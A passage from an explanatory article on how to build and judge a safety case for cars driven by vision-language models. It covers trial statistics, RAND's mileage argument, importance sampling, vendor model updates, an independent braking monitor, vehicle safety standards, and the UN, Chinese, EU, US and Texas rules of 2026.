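| The command comes too late | The slowest times from camera to brakes, measured in emergencies | NVIDIA's 160–190 milliseconds excludes the brakes |
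| The model brakes for nothing | About 30,000 hours of ordinary driving without a false stop | Fewer than one in five of VLAlert's alert seconds were justified |
| Glare or dirt hides the road | Tests showing that the car notices and slows down | Qwen3.5 stayed about as confident in glare while its accuracy fell |
| Another car follows closely | Tests with traffic behind | Nothing followed the van |

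Some of these gaps are practical to fill. A hundred test cars driving ten hours a day would cover 30,000 hours in a month. A test track that staged 20 emergencies a day would take 150 days to stage 3,000. It is harder to show that the staged emergencies resemble the ones on real streets and that the list of hazards is complete. The table has no row for a person lying in the road, for example. People who didn't build the system should review the case, because they have less reason to overlook what is missing.

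### Why 3,000 emergencies?

If a system fails in a share p of emergencies, the chance that it gets through n independent emergencies without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, testers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. For a failure limit of 1 in 1,000, the exact number of trials is 2,995. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 emergencies would pass this test about one time in twenty.

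Many good systems would also fail a test that requires 3,000 trials without a failure. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the limit, would pass only 37% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a system would have to fail in only about 1 in 58,000 emergencies. Testers can allow for bad luck by planning a longer test, with about 4,700 trials if they permit one failure or 6,300 if they permit two. But they have to choose the plan beforehand, and if they repair the system after a failure, they have to restart the count because the repaired system is a different one.

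The same calculation shows how little a small test can establish. The van never stopped unnecessarily in five runs without a dummy. A van that stopped unnecessarily in 45% of such runs would still have a 5% chance of that result.

The formula also assumes the trials are independent. Suppose a developer builds 100 scenes and makes 30 variants of each by changing the pedestrian's clothes and the colour of the parked van. If a model fails one variant, it will probably fail others. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per scene and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials count as about 194 independent trials, which support a limit of roughly 1 in 65.

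The trials must also be representative of real emergencies. If 5% of those emergencies involve children on scooters and the test includes none, a model could pass all 3,000 trials and still hit every child on a scooter. Its real failure rate would be at least 5%, 50 times the limit.

### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Showing that driverless cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take billions of miles.

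Waymo's robotaxis have since driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, so a large operator can now reach such distances. But a company can't log that many miles before its first launch, and its software changes as the miles add up.

One reply to RAND is to count events that are more common than deaths. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the figure Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough for the equivalent claim. Near misses and hard braking are more common still. Engineers call these leading indicators because they can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. However, the evidence linking near misses to crashes comes mostly from human driving. Drivers who react late have many near misses before they crash. A model that brakes promptly for nearly everyone but doesn't recognise a person in a carnival costume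 may have no near misses before its first collision.

Testers can also choose dangerous scenes far more often than they occur in traffic, then correct for that choice:

estimated crash rate = (1/N) Σ cᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is how often scene xᵢ occurs in real traffic, and q(xᵢ) is how often the testers use it. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in every 10,000 drives down a street, and testers stage this in half their runs. Then about 500 of every 1,000 runs include such a pedestrian, and each crash in those runs counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.

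This requires far less driving, but the estimate then depends on assumptions about how often each scene occurs. If the pedestrian steps out three times as often as assumed, the estimated crash rate for that scene is a third of the true one. A scene that nobody thought of has a q of zero and is left out of the estimate. This is a particular problem for vision-language models, because the main reason for using them is to handle unforeseen scenes.

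Simulators make such tests cheap and harmless. A model that hits a simulated pedestrian clearly needs more work, but a clean simulator record is weaker evidence that a model is safe. Because simulated and real results can disagree, as ReCogDrive's did, developers have to run some of the same scenes in simulation and in the real world and show that the results match, including the failures.

### Evidence that goes out of date

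All of this applies to any driving system. A general-purpose model, especially one that runs on its vendor's servers, causes additional problems.

The carmaker usually doesn't know what data the vendor trained the model on, so it can't check whether the data included, for example, wheelchair users on unlit roads. It also can't rule out that the test scenes were in the training data. Many driving data sets are public, and a model trained on the clips and their answers may score higher than it would on a new street. A serious test needs recordings that the carmaker has never published or sent to the vendor.

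Updating a model can make its earlier test results obsolete. According to a document on AI in vehicle safety systems summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, a retrained model counts as a new version of the system, so the manufacturer has to verify, validate and assess it again, then control how the update reaches the cars. *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), a paper from UNECE, the UN body behind many vehicle rules, also recommends that AI updates not significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes.

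A chatbot vendor may release a new model every few months and retire the old one. If testing the 3,000 emergencies takes 150 days and the vendor replaces the model every 120 days, the test never finishes. Repeating only part of the test is risky because a model whose failure rate had tripled from 1 to 3 in 1,000 would still have a 22% chance of completing 500 trials without a failure. An update that improves one test score can also make the model perform worse in emergencies, as open-loop training did for AutoVLA.

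The carmaker could instead require a frozen version of the model by contract, or install a model whose parameters it can download and keep. It would also have to freeze the prompt, the image settings and the software that runs the model. Test results would then stay valid for longer, though streets and traffic would still change.

Even a frozen model may give different answers to the same image. Always choosing the most probable token removes most of this variation, but small rounding differences on shared servers can still change an answer. The formula remains valid with random answers if each trial uses a new scene and the same settings as the car. Running a scene several times and counting only the best answer invalidates it. Repeated runs are still useful for diagnosis, because a model that brakes in nine out of ten runs needs a different fix from one that never brakes. A refusal counts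 as a failure, whatever the reason.

If connection problems keep a hosted model's answer from arriving in time in 0.1% of emergencies, the car reaches the failure limit of 1 in 1,000 even if every answer that does arrive is perfect. When a server goes down, every car that depends on it also loses the model at once, possibly during the same storm or evacuation that makes driving harder.

### A simple monitor with its own brakes

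A developer can make the safety case easier to prove by giving the model less power. A separate program, which engineers call a monitor, checks the model's commands and has a simple fallback ready. The monitor should contain no language model, run on its own computer and use other sensors, such as radar and lidar. For the car in the example, it could apply three rules:

- If no fresh command arrives within 0.2 seconds, slow down and stop.
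- If radar or lidar detects an obstacle that the car can avoid only by braking now, brake hard, whatever the model has ordered.
- If the model orders hard braking but the other sensors detect nothing, brake at no more than 2 m/s².

The last rule limits the harm when the model reports a pedestrian who isn't there. In the earlier example, where a car follows 10 metres behind at 50 km/h, the following driver could then avoid a collision by braking at about 2.4 m/s², which is comfortable.

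But the rule does harm if the pedestrian is real and the other sensors missed her. If she is 25 metres ahead and the brakes take effect after 0.3 seconds, hard braking would stop the car in time, but braking at 2 m/s² would leave it still moving at 38 km/h when it hit her. The developer has to decide which error is more likely, and the safety case needs evidence for that decision.

How much a monitor helps depends on whether it fails at the same moments as the model:

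P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the model missed)

Suppose two systems each miss 1% of emergencies. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same emergency 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that 10% of emergencies happen in the dark, and that each system independently misses a tenth of those and none of the others. Each still misses 1% overall, but both miss 1 in 1,000, which is ten times as often. Separate sensors reduce this overlap but don't remove it, since heavy rain can affect both cameras and lidar. Testers therefore have to test both systems together in the conditions that are hard for both, rather than multiply their separate failure rates.

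The monitor also has to be fast. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a safeguard can add so much delay that a correct decision comes too late. The monitor should therefore run alongside the model instead of waiting for its answer.

A monitor that measures distances can't catch a model's mistakes about what a scene means. If the model mistakes an officer's signal to stop for permission to go, the monitor won't brake as long as the lane is clear. It also can't detect that the car is driving the wrong way up an empty one-way street or towards a flooded underpass. Developers can limit such errors by restricting what the model may decide, as VLM-CASE does by accepting only labels from a fixed list, but then the model can contribute less.

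The fallback may also be the wrong action. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but this time the car should have stayed where it was. A safety case has to cover the hazards the fallback can cause and include tests of it.

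### What the standards cover

Between them, four documents cover most of this work for road vehicles, but none was designed around a general-purpose model that a carmaker rents from another company.

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. The rating determines how strict the development process must be. Unnecessary hard braking at speed can rate high, because the driver behind may have little chance to avoid a crash. The standard fits computer hardware and ordinary software well, and it would apply to the monitor. But a language model can miss a child even when every component works as built. Engineers are also expected to trace software back to written requirements, which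 nobody can do for billions of learned parameters.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when glare blinds a working camera or a driver misuses a feature. A language model's failures are much more like these hazards than like faults. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The aim is to make known hazards acceptably rare and to find as many unknown ones as possible. But developers must look for the conditions that trigger a failure, and for these models the search has no obvious end, because the trigger could be snow, an unusual hat, the wording of the prompt or a sentence on a billboard.

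ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses AI in production road vehicles, including wrong outputs and hardware errors. It describes properties that a developer can use to argue that the risk is not unreasonable. It focuses on machine learning in general rather than particular methods such as deep neural networks. Its clause on data is difficult to apply when only the vendor knows the training data. The document covers how an AI component in the car interacts with AI outside it, but not how the outside AI is developed. A model on a company's servers therefore falls partly outside its scope, even if that model controls the brakes. ISO plans to revise the document.

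UL 4600, now in its third edition, covers the safety case as a whole for vehicles that operate without human supervision. UL includes mining vehicles in the standard's scope, so a developer could use it alongside the separate safety rules for mines. Its topic lists help developers find missing hazards, but UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* presents the requirements as necessary and possibly not sufficient. A developer can write a well-organized argument around a model, but the evidence is weak if it rests on the vendor's testing and the vendor won't show how it tested the model.

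### What regulators require in late 2026

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved two closely matched sets of rules for automated driving. They have different legal effects.

China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that voted to establish the Global Technical Regulation on 24 June, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), which collects the session reports. The regulation doesn't bind carmakers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, says each signatory is expected to start bringing all or part of it into national law, or to explain why it can't.

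The parallel UN Regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. The official notice, dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the June vote (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

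Under the new rules, manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test tools, a recorder in the vehicle and continuous monitoring after launch, UN News reports. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. The NHTSA notice also lists a safety case among the requirements. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, noted that the draft didn't set one simple pass mark. That leaves room for new technology, but a lot depends on the people who judge the safety case. UNECE's *AI*, a proposal for a working group, warned that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. A UN reference document on the subject isn't due until June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

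A mandatory Chinese standard that takes effect on 1 July 2027 requires simulation, field and road tests for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Level 3 cars drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, while Level 4 cars don't need that person within the conditions they are designed for. The standard applies first to new vehicle types and a year later to all types. If a Level 4 system can't continue driving, the car must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how serious the failure is.

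China is also preparing guidance on AI. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, lists six drafts of non-binding guidance published for comment in November, including one on testing end-to-end systems. It also describes court guidance from September that lets judges order manufacturers to hand over a car's records after a crash. For a car with a language model, those records should identify the prompt and the model version.

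The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the EU's approval procedure for fully automated vehicles in March 2026. In the United States, Congress has been considering national rules. A draft bill discussed in January would require manufacturers to submit a safety case but let them certify it themselves, Smart Cities Dive reports. In February, a House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set safety standards and override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). In May, a House committee voted 62–2 for a transport bill with a framework for commercial vehicles, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). After these committee votes, both bills still had to pass Congress.

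Since 28 May 2026, Texas has required companies that carry passengers or goods in driverless vehicles to have state authorization, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new rules to cases in which robotaxis blocked first responders. Each company must give the state's public safety department a plan for how first responders should deal with its vehicles. The vehicles must have a recording device and be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if the driving system fails.

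These are sensible requirements, but they provide little evidence that a car will brake for a pedestrian. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) shows that the applicant or manufacturer states in writing that the vehicles comply, and the department must approve any application that meets its rules. The authorization doesn't expire. If a vehicle is unsafe, the department must normally send a notice and allow time for a correction before suspending the authorization. It can take such action only when the driving could cause serious bodily injury, according to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). A language model could therefore drive cars on Texas streets without any outside expert examining a safety case for it.

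Experience after launch can still overturn a safety case. In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets after two traffic incidents led California regulators to intervene (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). In effect, the company removed freeways from its operational design domain, though its cars could continue on other roads. A developer can prepare for this by stating in the safety case which events would make it withdraw its claim of safety and who has the authority to stop the cars.
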